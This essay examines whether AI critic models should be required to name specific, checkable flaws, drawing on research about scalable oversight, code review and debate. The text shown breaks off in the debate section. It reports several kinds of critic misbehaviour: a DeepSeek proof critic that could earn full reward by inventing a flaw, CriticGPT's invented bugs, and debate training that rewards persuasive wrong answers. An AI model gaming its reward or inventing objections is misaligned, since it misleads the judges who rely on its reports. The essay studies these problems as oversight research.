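# Should AI critics have to point to specific, checkable flaws?

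## What the rule would ask of a critic

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work and writes objections to it for someone who has to decide whether the work is good enough. Software companies run such critics on computer code, and researchers have tried them on scientific papers and on the answers of other AI systems. Whoever sets up a critic must decide what counts as an objection. One strict rule is that the critic must name a particular flaw, and the person judging the work must be able to check that the flaw is there.

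OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) contains a small example that meets this standard. The task is to write a Python function that opens a file but can't be used to reach files outside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's solution works out the file's full path and then uses startswith() to check whether that path begins with the text "/safedir". CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code, quotes that line and objects that the check is insecure because users could get around it with symlinks (disk entries that redirect to another location) or by giving a directory a similar name. For example, the path /safedir_old/passwords.txt passes the check because it begins with "/safedir", even though it lies outside the directory.

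CriticGPT also recommends using the function os.path.commonpath "or a more robust method" instead. That function compares whole directory names, which stops the look-alike directory, but it does not follow symlinks, so on its own it leaves the symlink hole open. A programmer can find this out in a few minutes because the objection is specific enough to test each part separately.

In this example, the author makes the work, the critic raises objections to it, and the judge reads both and decides. The author is ChatGPT, the critic is CriticGPT, and the judge is one of the people OpenAI pays to rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI uses the ratings to train ChatGPT. A person or an AI system can fill any of the three roles. At a scientific conference, the researchers are the authors, the reviewers are the critics, and the chair who recommends acceptance or rejection is the judge. Under the strict answer,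 called the specificity rule here, an objection counts only if the critic names a particular flaw that the judge can check.

Judges want AI critics because they can no longer check everything alone. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose output exceeds what people can evaluate unaided. Some output is too difficult for reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper behind CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report that contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent around fifty minutes on each review and still sometimes did not know the software libraries involved. The amount of output is also a problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and warn that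 volume may overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for experts. Anthropic describes one response in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, where a team of AI agents reviews nearly every code change at the company and attaches comments to specific bugs, while a person still decides whether the change goes in.

### Content, location and checkability

"Be specific" can mean at least three things, and people who grade reviews disagree about which of them they mean. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, a comment is specific if it pinpoints a concrete element such as a section or an equation. Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, call that property grounding and use "specificity" for how clearly a comment states what is wrong. The scoring guide in *ActReview* (2026), a project on AI-written reviews, combines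 all three: "Specific what, exact where, and step-by-step how".

The first demand is that an objection state definitely what is wrong, not just that something is. *Specifying*, a textbook chapter on clarifying arguments, lists four ways a statement can fall short: ambiguity (it could mean two different things), generality (it covers a wide range), vagueness (it has no sharp boundary) and emptiness (nobody can tell what it refers to). "The evaluation has problems" is too general to be useful. An objection can be definite without giving every detail. In the chapter's example, someone who has to meet a bald man in a brown suit on a street corner would gain nothing from knowing how many hairs he has. Similarly, "This loop never ends if the list is empty" is definite enough for any programmer.

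Location is the place in the work where the flaw is, such as a line, an equation or a step in a proof. An objection is checkable if the judge assessing it has the time, skill and access to confirm or refute it.

A criticism can identify a fault, give its location or be checkable, and each is possible without the others. Sadallah and colleagues quote a review comment that some figures need captions defining all their variables. The request is clear, but the author cannot tell which figures it means. Another comment complains that one method seems out of place in a particular figure, which tells the author where the problem is but not what it is. A criticism can also be checkable without giving either the fault or its location. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, built a test in which a model analyses an answer and then judges it correct or incorrect.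 For programs, the true verdict depends on unit tests, which are small automatic trials of the code. A bare "incorrect" names no flaw and no line, yet anyone who has the unit tests can check it in seconds. Conversely, a critic may quote line 212 of a program and explain exactly how two processes can overwrite each other's data there, but a judge who has never written that sort of code will be unable to tell whether the critic is right.

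Combining the demands can make it harder for graders to agree. Sadallah and colleagues put grounding and specificity on a single five-point scale and asked three people to grade each of 1,430 review comments. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, the graders scored 0.435 on this scale and 0.495 to 0.614 on the other three. Sadallah and colleagues attribute this to subjectivity, but mixing two properties in one scale would also lower agreement.

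Location in particular is overrated. CriticGPT attaches every comment to a passage that it quotes from the answer, which is a real help to a programmer with the code on the screen. But ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for computational linguistics conferences, gives its reviewers an example of a comment that is better without line numbers. In the first version, the reviewer cites a decoding method at line 723 and a dataset at line 512, and is concerned that there may be too little training data for the two together. The preferred version raises the same concern but identifies the method by the paper it came from and the dataset as Hausa newswire. The judge here is an area chair, an expert who weighs the reviews and may not have read the paper, but who can follow the second version without looking up the lines.

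So it makes little sense to call an objection checkable without adding for whom. Skill matters, as the contractors who did not know the libraries show. So does access: those contractors could run the code and consult manuals, which an area chair with three reviews and a deadline cannot do for an experiment. And time matters enough that OpenAI has written it into a formula. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the successor to CriticGPT, which reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. They want it to raise the findings that maximise

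p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the finding is correct, S is what the judge saves if it is, V is the cost of verifying it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. (The letters are shorter than theirs; the formula is the same.) A finding is worth raising when this quantity is above zero, which works out as p greater than (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose that catching a bug saves ten hours and a false alarm costs two. If the judge can verify the finding in one hour, it is worth raising at any probability above 25%. If a less experienced judge needs five hours, the threshold climbs to 58%. The critic and the objection have not changed at all. On this accounting, checkability is a price and comes in degrees, which will matter for any rule that treats it as a yes-or-no condition.

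### Concerns that have no single place

CriticGPT's developers worked only with localized flaws, meaning those a critic can show at one identifiable place in the work. OpenAI concedes that real mistakes can spread across many parts of an answer. McAleese and colleagues add that such bugs may be hard to locate and explain, and that they had not investigated them.

An objection without a single location is a diffuse concern. The label covers three things that have little else in common.

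A distributed flaw is spread across many parts of the work, none of which is wrong enough to count as a flaw on its own. An adequacy objection is that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, though no step is false. An inarticulate suspicion is a judgement that something is wrong, for reasons the critic cannot state. Sadallah and colleagues rate a comment close to this last kind two out of five for verifiability. In it, a reviewer thinks a method should not achieve good results and half remembers a paper in which the same idea failed.

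The first two are faults in the work, and a patient critic can often describe them exactly. With inarticulate suspicion, the trouble lies with the critic, who can't say what is wrong. If there is a flaw, it may be in a single line that the critic hasn't found. On the page, such a suspicion can look identical to an objection whose grounds the critic knows but hasn't bothered to write down.

A critic's performance can be measured by its precision, the share of its objections that are right, and its recall, the share of the real flaws that it catches. If a program has ten flaws and a critic raises eight objections, six of which correctly identify different flaws, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. An objection to a flaw that does not exist is a false alarm, which researchers also call a hallucinated flaw when the critic is an AI system. A nitpick is a correct objection that is too minor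 to affect the decision. It does not lower precision as defined here, but it still takes up the judge's time.

The specificity rule can only remove objections from a fixed set, so it cannot raise recall. It raises precision if the objections it removes are wrong more often than those it keeps. How much it reduces recall is difficult to measure, because someone has to compile a list of the real flaws. The code tests for CriticGPT used bugs that contractors had planted or that an earlier reviewer had caught. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that one of their test sets includes only issues that people had already identified. A flaw that nobody can point to will rarely get onto such a list, so a rule that discards such flaws will appear not to reduce recall.

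### Seven objections put to the test

The table applies the three demands to seven objections, two of which differ only in whether the critic cites a predecessor. The judge is a competent reader in the field who has an hour, the work and a library, but not the author's raw data.

| Objection | Definite content? | Location? | Can this judge check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The startswith() test lets users out of /safedir | Yes | One line | Yes, in minutes |
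| The study has no control group | Yes | None; the fault is an omission | Yes, by looking for one |
| "Not novel", no predecessor cited | Hardly; it leaves open what came before | None | No; the search has no natural end |
| "Not novel", predecessor cited | Yes | The claim of novelty, set beside the earlier work | Yes, by reading the earlier work |
| Many small choices all favour the conclusion | Yes, once the critic lists them | Spread over the whole study | Each choice, yes; their joint effect, not without the data |
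| The benchmark is too narrow for the claim | Yes, if the critic names what it leaves out | Two places, neither of them wrong | The gap, yes; its importance takes judgement |
| An expert senses that the proof strategy cannot work | Little; that it fails, not why | None | No, short of settling the proof |

The lack of a control group (a set of patients, say, who do not get the treatment) is a definite flaw, but a critic has no line to quote for it. AI critics find such gaps hard to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI models pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. When it was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Fox and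 colleagues' explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to look at. Listing the facts established in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of their two methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2%. *AbsenceBench* (2025) supports the same explanation, since models were substantially better at detecting missing text when placeholders marked the gaps. Physicians seem not to share this weakness. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, they caught omissions about as often as other errors. Once a critic has named the missing item, the judge only has to check whether that item is there, so the lack of a line number does no harm under the specificity rule.

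A claim that a paper is not novel is much easier to check when the critic cites the earlier work. ACL Rolling Review requires such a reference and treats a bare "not novel" as a defect in the review. With a reference, the judge can read one earlier paper instead of searching the literature, and a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the paper is novel.

The clearest example of a distributed flaw is a study with many small choices. Suppose the researchers made twelve decisions, such as which patients to exclude, when to stop collecting data and which variables to adjust for. Each is defensible, and each nudges the result the same way. The researchers can truthfully say of each choice that it does not change the outcome by itself, but it doesn't follow that the choices together do not change it. *Specifying* calls this mistake arguing from the heap, as in reasoning that because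 one small dessert will not make me fat, no number of them will. If each decision could as easily have gone either way, independently of the others, all twelve would favour the conclusion by chance once in 4,096 times. The objection to that pattern is definite, but a critic who had to pick one of the twelve choices and defend the charge there would lose.

Trębacz and colleagues raise the narrow-benchmark objection against their own work. A reviewer that recovers a large share of known bugs won't necessarily recover a large share of all bugs. Inferring the second from the first would be a mistake, even though neither statement contains an error on its own. ACL Rolling Review has a sensible test for such objections. It tells reviewers that almost any paper would be more complete with some further experiment, and that the lack of one is a fault only if the paper's argument depends on it. To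 have content, then, an adequacy objection has to name the claim, the evidence and what the evidence leaves open.

The expert's doubt about a proof is the hardest case. Sadallah and colleagues reproduce a milder example, in which a reviewer finds a theorem about neural networks very surprising because results of that kind usually need strong assumptions and this one has almost none. They use the comment to illustrate their top mark for verifiability, since the reviewer gives a sound reason. But that reason only makes the theorem less likely to be true, and a judge couldn't use it to confirm that the theorem is false. Their scale measures how well a critic supports an objection, and a judge may still be unable to settle a well-supported one. The expert in the table has less to offer than this reviewer, and nobody can offer more than that expert when the argument is obfuscated, meaning that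 it is long and known to contain an error that neither side can find.

If the rule insisted on all three demands, it would exclude the objection about the missing control group, and few people who like the rule can want that. The version worth arguing about requires definite content and checkability. Location is useful because it usually makes a claim easier to check. This version admits some diffuse concerns. It excludes the expert's sense about the proof outright, and whether it admits the concern about the twelve choices depends on whether the judge can get the data.

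### How strict the rule could be

The rule can also vary in strictness. In the strictest version, the judge discards every objection that doesn't point to a specific, checkable flaw. In milder versions, the judge gives such an objection less weight or asks the critic to make it specific.

ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* describe several ways to deal with a poor review. If a reviewer writes "not novel" without references, or "too few experiments" without saying which are missing, the chair can ask the reviewer to fix it. Authors can also complain about such a review, and a chair who finds the complaint justified takes it into account in the final recommendation. In rare cases of serious malpractice, the chair can post a notice that a review "will be disregarded in the assessment". This notice discards the entire review, so it is less precise than a rule about single objections.

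AI critics tend to discard unsupported criticisms, often before the judge sees them. The search procedure that assembles CriticGPT's critiques works in rounds, and between rounds it deletes the last paragraph if it quotes no passage from the answer. Anthropic's agents try to verify each bug and filter out the ones they take for false positives, so that the engineer gets a short list. This keeps the list accurate (engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect), but an engineer can't give even a little weight to a concern the agents filtered out.

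Giving a critic's unexplained worries less weight avoids that loss, but the judge then needs some idea of how often they turn out to be right. A new AI system may have no track record.

Sending objections back works best when the critic has a reason but has not written it down. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) reports a trial of software that sends comments back before the reviewer submits them. REVAS grades draft comments on the same four qualities that Sadallah and colleagues defined, and reviewers can revise or ignore the result. In the March 2026 round it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the reviews scored better overall after revision. However, REVAS itself produced those scores, and it has access only to the review, not the paper, so it can detect that a comment has become more specific but not whether it is true. That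 is a serious gap when the critic started with a suspicion they could not put into words, because a critic with no reason to give may well make one up if the objection keeps coming back until it contains one.

How much this matters depends on which objections fail the rule. If nearly all of them are false alarms or idle complaints, a judge who ignores them loses very little and saves a good deal of time. But if some point to serious flaws that no critic could put in a form this judge can check, a judge who follows the rule will approve bad work. Do these objections include enough real flaws to be worth a judge's attention, and can a judge use them without accepting the false alarms too?

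## The argument that a flaw is easier to check than to find

Defenders of the specificity rule think it is worth the real flaws that a judge will miss, and their case has four premises:

1. Checking a flaw that a critic has named costs a judge less than finding it.
2. Making critics name flaws filters out false alarms.
3. People can agree on whether a critic has named a real flaw, so developers can use their verdicts to train better critics.
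4. An author can answer a named flaw, either by fixing it or by showing that it isn't there.

### Checking costs less than finding

Experts can miss a flaw that almost anyone could confirm once somebody points it out. Hard2Verify is a test set of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, in which mathematicians with PhD-level training marked each step right or wrong. One problem concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution states that every cut must run right across the big rectangle, making the pieces parallel strips, and the mathematicians passed it. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, re-examined the set and found that this statement is false. A reader can confirm this in a minute by drawing a square divided into one rectangle across the top half and two small squares side by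 side underneath. The cut between the small squares stops halfway up, and no point is a corner of all three pieces.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, builds on the idea that a flaw is easier to check than to find, and one of its test tasks shows why. A model has to set a list of letters to true or false so that every clause of a long formula is true. A judge must check every clause to approve the answer but needs only one false clause to reject it. If a critic names the clause "not g, or f, or a", and the answer has made g true and both f and a false, the judge can reject the answer after looking up three values. The critic saves the judge work only when the judge rejects an answer, because a critic that names no false clause hasn't shown that there is none.

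Nie and colleagues tested the premise directly on 94 solutions to research-level mathematics problems, which people had already labelled valid or invalid. They used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a judge who finds the material too difficult. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged one alleged error at a time and had to say whether that error made the proof invalid.

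The comparison overstates the advantage of checking, because someone has to find the alleged errors first. Nie and colleagues therefore built OSVerify, a system that both finds and checks errors. One part reads the whole proof, splits it into two pieces, then splits those again, listing possible errors at each level. Another part, with access to the full proof, judges each alleged error separately, 16 times, as not real, minor or substantial. The system rejects the proof if a large enough share of the 16 judgements on any one error are "substantial".

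The rival method, voting, collected 16 verdicts on the whole proof from the same model and counted them. Nie and colleagues set both methods to wrongly reject at most 5% of valid proofs. Voting then caught 35.9% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify caught 58.0%. OSVerify also did better when both had the same computing budget. This comes close to a test of the specificity rule, because voting rejects a proof on verdicts alone, while OSVerify rejects one only for a named error that has survived a check. The results clearly favor the rule for proofs, at least with this model.

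The system also misses many invalid proofs. After Nie and colleagues trained the checking part, the system caught 62.3% of them with a permitted wrongful rejection rate of 5%, and only 62.7% when the rate was doubled to 10%. For more than a third of the invalid proofs, the system probably never points to an error that its checker will confirm, so permitting more wrongful rejections doesn't help. Nie and colleagues also chose the cut-off scores on the same proofs they tested, which makes both OSVerify and voting look better than they would in use. When they fixed the cut-off in advance on other problems, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no solutions at all.

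One objection is that a flaw can be easier to check than to find and still be hard to check, and that some fields offer nothing small enough to check. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) say that a field admits witnesses if a wrong answer always comes with some object, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that certifies the error and that a judge can verify from a short excerpt. They expect mathematics and programming to meet this condition broadly. They exclude subjective evaluation, and also claims that something exists when the author gives no way to construct it.

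Marro and colleagues turned a formal version of the rule into a mathematics benchmark. Eight models wrote questions in 44 areas, answered each other's questions and criticised the answers. Each critique consisted of a claim and a witness, and a judge with a fixed budget could uphold it, reject it or leave it unresolved. An answer counted as correct if no critique of it succeeded. A panel of AI judges voted first, and people with master's degrees or doctorates spent about 90 hours settling the cases on which the panel split. Marro and colleagues then replaced the human judges with each model in turn. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering the questions, produced a ranking of the eight models that correlated with the human one at 0.98 or better.

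That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise systems cleverer than themselves, but a ranking of eight very unequal models can stay the same even if many of the decisions behind it are wrong. The benchmark also missed errors. Among 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question that no critic had refuted, Marro and colleagues found 160 pairs (4.2%) that contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. For pairs of the strongest models, the rate was 0.4% or lower. They take this as a sign that the method misses less as models improve. But strong models may also make the same mistakes, in which case their wrong answers would not contradict each other.

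### Eight critiques for each summary

Whether a critic's suggestions help people is a separate question. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 with models far weaker than today's. Contractors had to write down everything they could find wrong with a short summary of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story.

A model wrote some of the summaries, a person wrote others honestly, and the same person wrote a further set with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. For each of these three kinds, one contractor worked alone and another had help from the model, which makes six conditions. The model helped by writing eight critiques at different randomness settings. The software removed duplicates and sorted the rest by the model's estimate of how useful each one was. Contractors could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it, though they edited only 15.3% of those they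 adopted.

With help, contractors found about 50% more to criticise and took only slightly longer. The people who had planted the flaws judged that contractors found them 45% of the time with help and 27% without, give or take five points in each case. They also judged 71% of the critiques written with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those written without it.

So the critic raised recall with almost no loss of precision. But the contractors also made more false objections, because they wrote more critiques overall. Saunders and colleagues count 0.96 valid critiques per summary with help and 0.62 without, which implies roughly 0.39 and 0.23 invalid ones. Someone who had to answer each objection would have noticed the extra false ones. Even with eight suggestions in front of them, the contractors missed more than half of the planted flaws.

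Most of the model's critiques pointed to something missing from the summary, so they didn't need a line to quote. But every critique said something specific. Nobody tested a condition in which the model only warned that the summary was flawed, and such a warning might have led contractors to recheck the text more carefully. How useful it would be depends on how often a model can tell that work is flawed but can't state the flaw (the discriminator-critic gap).

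### Training a critic on planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code that ChatGPT had written for ordinary assistant tasks. They trained CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method needs reliable ratings, but two contractors who compared the same pair of critiques often disagreed about which was better.

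The solution was to have contractors plant the flaws. Each contractor took a program written by ChatGPT, added a subtle bug and described the bug as if they had just caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this strictly. The same contractor then ranked three AI critiques of the program alongside their own description of the bug. Most of the training data came from this procedure.

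Planting bugs made the ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier ratings were the cause.

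This is the best evidence that specific flaws give developers a signal they can train on. But the contractors agreed because they only had to decide whether the critic had found a bug that somebody had already written down. If a critic raises a specific objection that nobody has written down, the contractors must work out for themselves whether it is right. McAleese and colleagues worried about this when critics make obscure claims.

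CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. For natural bugs that an earlier contractor had noticed, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Where CriticGPT raised a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases.

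However, the two percentages cover different sets of answers. The 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had raised a problem, and these were probably already worse than average. Part of the gain may therefore come from the critic picking out the right answers to recheck, which a warning without an explanation could also do. The experiment can't separate this effect from the value of the explanation.

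The training signal also led CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Contractors planted bugs that they could insert by editing a program and describe in a comment, so the critic became good at finding that kind. Bugs spread over many lines, which McAleese and colleagues did not investigate, would be hard to plant this way. Agreement among raters is useful, but developers who train a critic only on what raters can agree about will get one that looks for little else.

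McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of programs for hard competition problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues had needed to sample ChatGPT many times to get any correct solutions to these problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each program, and it couldn't spot the bugs. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a flaw is easy to check once it has been pointed out, because the critic gave the contractors no real flaws to check.

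### A search that makes the critic quote again

After training, McAleese and colleagues added a search that makes CriticGPT write longer critiques. Every comment in its format begins with a quotation from the answer, and the search exploits this:

1. The program begins the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to pick a passage and object to it. It does this four times and gets four different critiques.
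2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the signal that ends each of these critiques, along with any closing paragraph that quotes nothing, and adds another opening marker. The critic now has to find a further passage to object to, and again the program takes four continuations of each.
4. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, four from the opening round and eight from each of the other three.
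5. The program picks the critique with the highest total of the reward model's score and a fixed bonus for every passage quoted.

A larger bonus for each quoted passage favors longer critiques. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0 before the bonus, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one does, 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave between two and five quotations on average. The longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for the people rating ChatGPT's answers.

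Making critics name flaws doesn't filter out false alarms by itself, because a critic that has to quote another passage will quote one whether or not anything is wrong with it. The search is a fair test of this, since it attaches every objection to a passage. CriticGPT produced many more nitpicks and invented bugs than human reviewers did, and McAleese and colleagues describe the absolute rate as still quite high. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT fell in between, largely because contractors often deleted some of the model's comments.

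CriticGPT's review of the /safedir program identifies a real security hole, but it also quotes the line that opens the file and objects that read mode doesn't support users who need to write. The task didn't ask for write access, so the comment is irrelevant, even though it makes a definite claim about a specific line and a programmer can check it in seconds.

False criticisms are easier to dismiss when they are specific. A judge can look at the line a comment cites and reject the comment if the flaw isn't there, which is harder to do with "this code has quality issues". But this works only if the judge checks, and OpenAI admits that its trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing invented bugs.

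### A second model to check the first

A developer can have another model do that checking. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did so at the Chinese company DeepSeek after noticing a loophole in their own training. Their critic reads a proof, lists its problems and marks it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal one. The training reward depended on how close the mark came to the one mathematicians had given, but not on the list of problems. The critic could therefore invent a flaw in a proof worth 0, mark it 0 and receive the full reward.

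To close the loophole, mathematicians graded a set of critiques on whether the flaws in them existed and justified the mark. A second model learned to give the same grades, and Shao and colleagues multiplied the critic's reward by the second model's grade. An invented flaw now lowered the critic's reward even when the mark was right. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second model awarded these grades and the critic had trained to earn them, so some of the rise may come from the critic learning what that model grades highly.

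More surprisingly, the critic's marks became no more accurate. Better reasons help anyone who has to repair a proof, but someone who only needs the verdict would have gained nothing.

The second model's instructions also require it to accept any critique that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. This check therefore guards only against false alarms, and the rest of the reward has to deal with flaws that the critic misses.

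Later in the project, Shao and colleagues used the two checks to produce training data without people. The critic examined each new proof many times, and the second model voted on whether the reported flaws were real. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no attempt found a legitimate flaw, the proof received full marks. This is the specificity rule in about its strictest form, so an invalid proof enters the training data as an example of a correct one if no critic can name its flaw.

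This does not seem to have mattered much for competition problems. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, and the last two rounds of training used only these labels. Human experts then gave the finished system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. But competition proofs are fairly short, and most of their errors are probably in a particular step.

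Anthropic's code reviewer, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* (2026) describes as a preview for business customers, has a similar filter. According to the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, the filter compares the agents' findings with how the code behaves, which is firmer evidence than another model's opinion. In DeepSeek's system, a single model ended up both finding flaws and checking them, so a misunderstanding that makes it invent a flaw could also make it confirm that flaw.

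In Anthropic's own use, 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines received findings, with an average of 7.5 issues. Engineers mark very few findings as incorrect, which is impressive at that volume. But this probably understates how many are wrong, because an engineer who disagrees with a comment can move on without marking it.

### Fewer comments that are more often right

Trębacz and colleagues put precision first in the code reviewer that succeeded CriticGPT because engineers will switch off or ignore a slow or noisy reviewer, which then catches nothing. They accepted a modest loss of recall in return for comments that engineers trust. A team can adjust this balance with written instructions, which can range from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

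Part of the reviewer's precision came from access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code, which also improved recall. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. This means that some false alarms come from missing context, and a developer can remove those without making the critic report fewer real flaws.

Inside OpenAI, authors change the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change. These figures measure whether a comment was useful enough to act on, which is a stricter standard than being correct because an author may ignore a true comment that is a nitpick. An author may also wrongly accept a false comment.

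Trębacz and colleagues recommend different balances for different settings. For automated checks that score a model's code during training, they want to catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if the checks are oversensitive. Nobody has to read those false alarms. The case for strictness is therefore strongest when a busy person receives the objections.

Their formula for deciding when to raise a finding also depends heavily on the stakes. In the example from the previous section, catching a bug saves ten hours and a false alarm wastes two. Suppose a critic senses a problem but can't say where, so the judge needs eight more hours to track it down. The warning is then worth raising only if it is at least 83% likely to be right. If catching the flaw would save a thousand hours, the threshold drops to 1%. That assumes the search succeeds, which it often won't. Even so, a rule that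 suits everyday code review can be badly wrong for a system where one missed flaw would be a disaster.

Precision can create what Trębacz and colleagues call a serious risk. A team that has learned to trust a reviewer's comments may also start to take a clean review as a guarantee that there are no flaws. The review can't guarantee this if the reviewer left out findings it was less certain about.

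### What an author can do with a named flaw

An author who hears that the test data overlaps with the training data can check, and then either fix the problem or show that there is no overlap, but one who hears only that "the evaluation is weak" can do little except ask what the critic means. Marro and colleagues build this kind of reply into their benchmark by giving the critic and author up to five turns each to argue over the claim before the judges vote. Either can concede early.

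But an author can concede a flaw without giving up the paper's main conclusions. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify, this time with frontier models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found a mistake in every one, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all 11 still held after revision. A judge who rejected any paper with a confirmed error would have rejected 11 important results.

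Outside mathematics, the link between a flaw and the conclusion is even weaker. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, Scott Alexander argues that real disagreements rarely depend on one false fact or one fallacy. If someone shows that a fact is false, most people drop it and make the same case on other grounds. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if that is true, we can't conclude that a lockdown was a bad idea until someone has estimated the size of the harm and weighed it against the benefits. A critic could therefore win or lose the argument about that claim without changing the conclusion.

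This also weakens the premise that checking a flaw takes little effort. A judge may be able to tell that a step is false by looking at that step alone. But to tell whether the conclusion still holds without it, the judge has to understand what depends on the step, which can mean reading much of the work. This is why OSVerify's checker needs access to the full proof. The extra work is small when the step is a minor lemma that is easy to repair. But in a policy argument with a dozen loosely connected supporting points, deciding how much one of them matters may take as long as judging the whole argument.

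A right of reply can also favour what is easy to defend over what is true. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Suppose a system must predict the next word in a document. It may predict very well by using thousands of small patterns that it can't put into words. If it could make a better case for a less likely word, training it to win debates may teach it to give that word instead. A critic whose reward depends on surviving the author's reply would likewise do better to raise a minor flaw that it can prove than a serious one that it can only make plausible.

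Authors could also exploit the rule by writing obscurely. When work is harder to follow, objections to it are harder to check, so fewer of them will count. Marro and colleagues guard against this by allowing a critic to object that nobody can check an answer within the judge's budget. The critic must still point to the specific undefined symbol or unjustified major claim. If the judge agrees, the answer fails, even though nobody has shown it to be wrong.

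## Whether judges check the flaws they are shown

Even a flaw that is quick to check is useful only to a judge who checks it, and the case for the specificity rule assumes that judges do. Suppose a critic writes that line 40 of a program divides by zero when the list is empty. This objection is equally specific whether it is true or false. To verify it, somebody has to run the program with an empty list, or read line 40 and work out what would happen. A judge who skips that step is taking the critic's word for it, and may trust the objection more than a vague complaint because the detail makes it look as if somebody has checked.

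Most of the evidence on whether judges check the flaws they are shown comes from experiments on debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. Two debaters defend different answers to a question and criticize each other's arguments before a judge who knows less than they do. The method relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell.

### Quotations that a judge can trust

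In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story, but the judge could not. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so the judge knew they were word for word. Other judges questioned a single adviser instead, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. Judges nearly always started close to 50% confidence. They picked the right answer in 84% of debates and in 74% of sessions with an adviser.

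*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with AI debaters. Software marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time.

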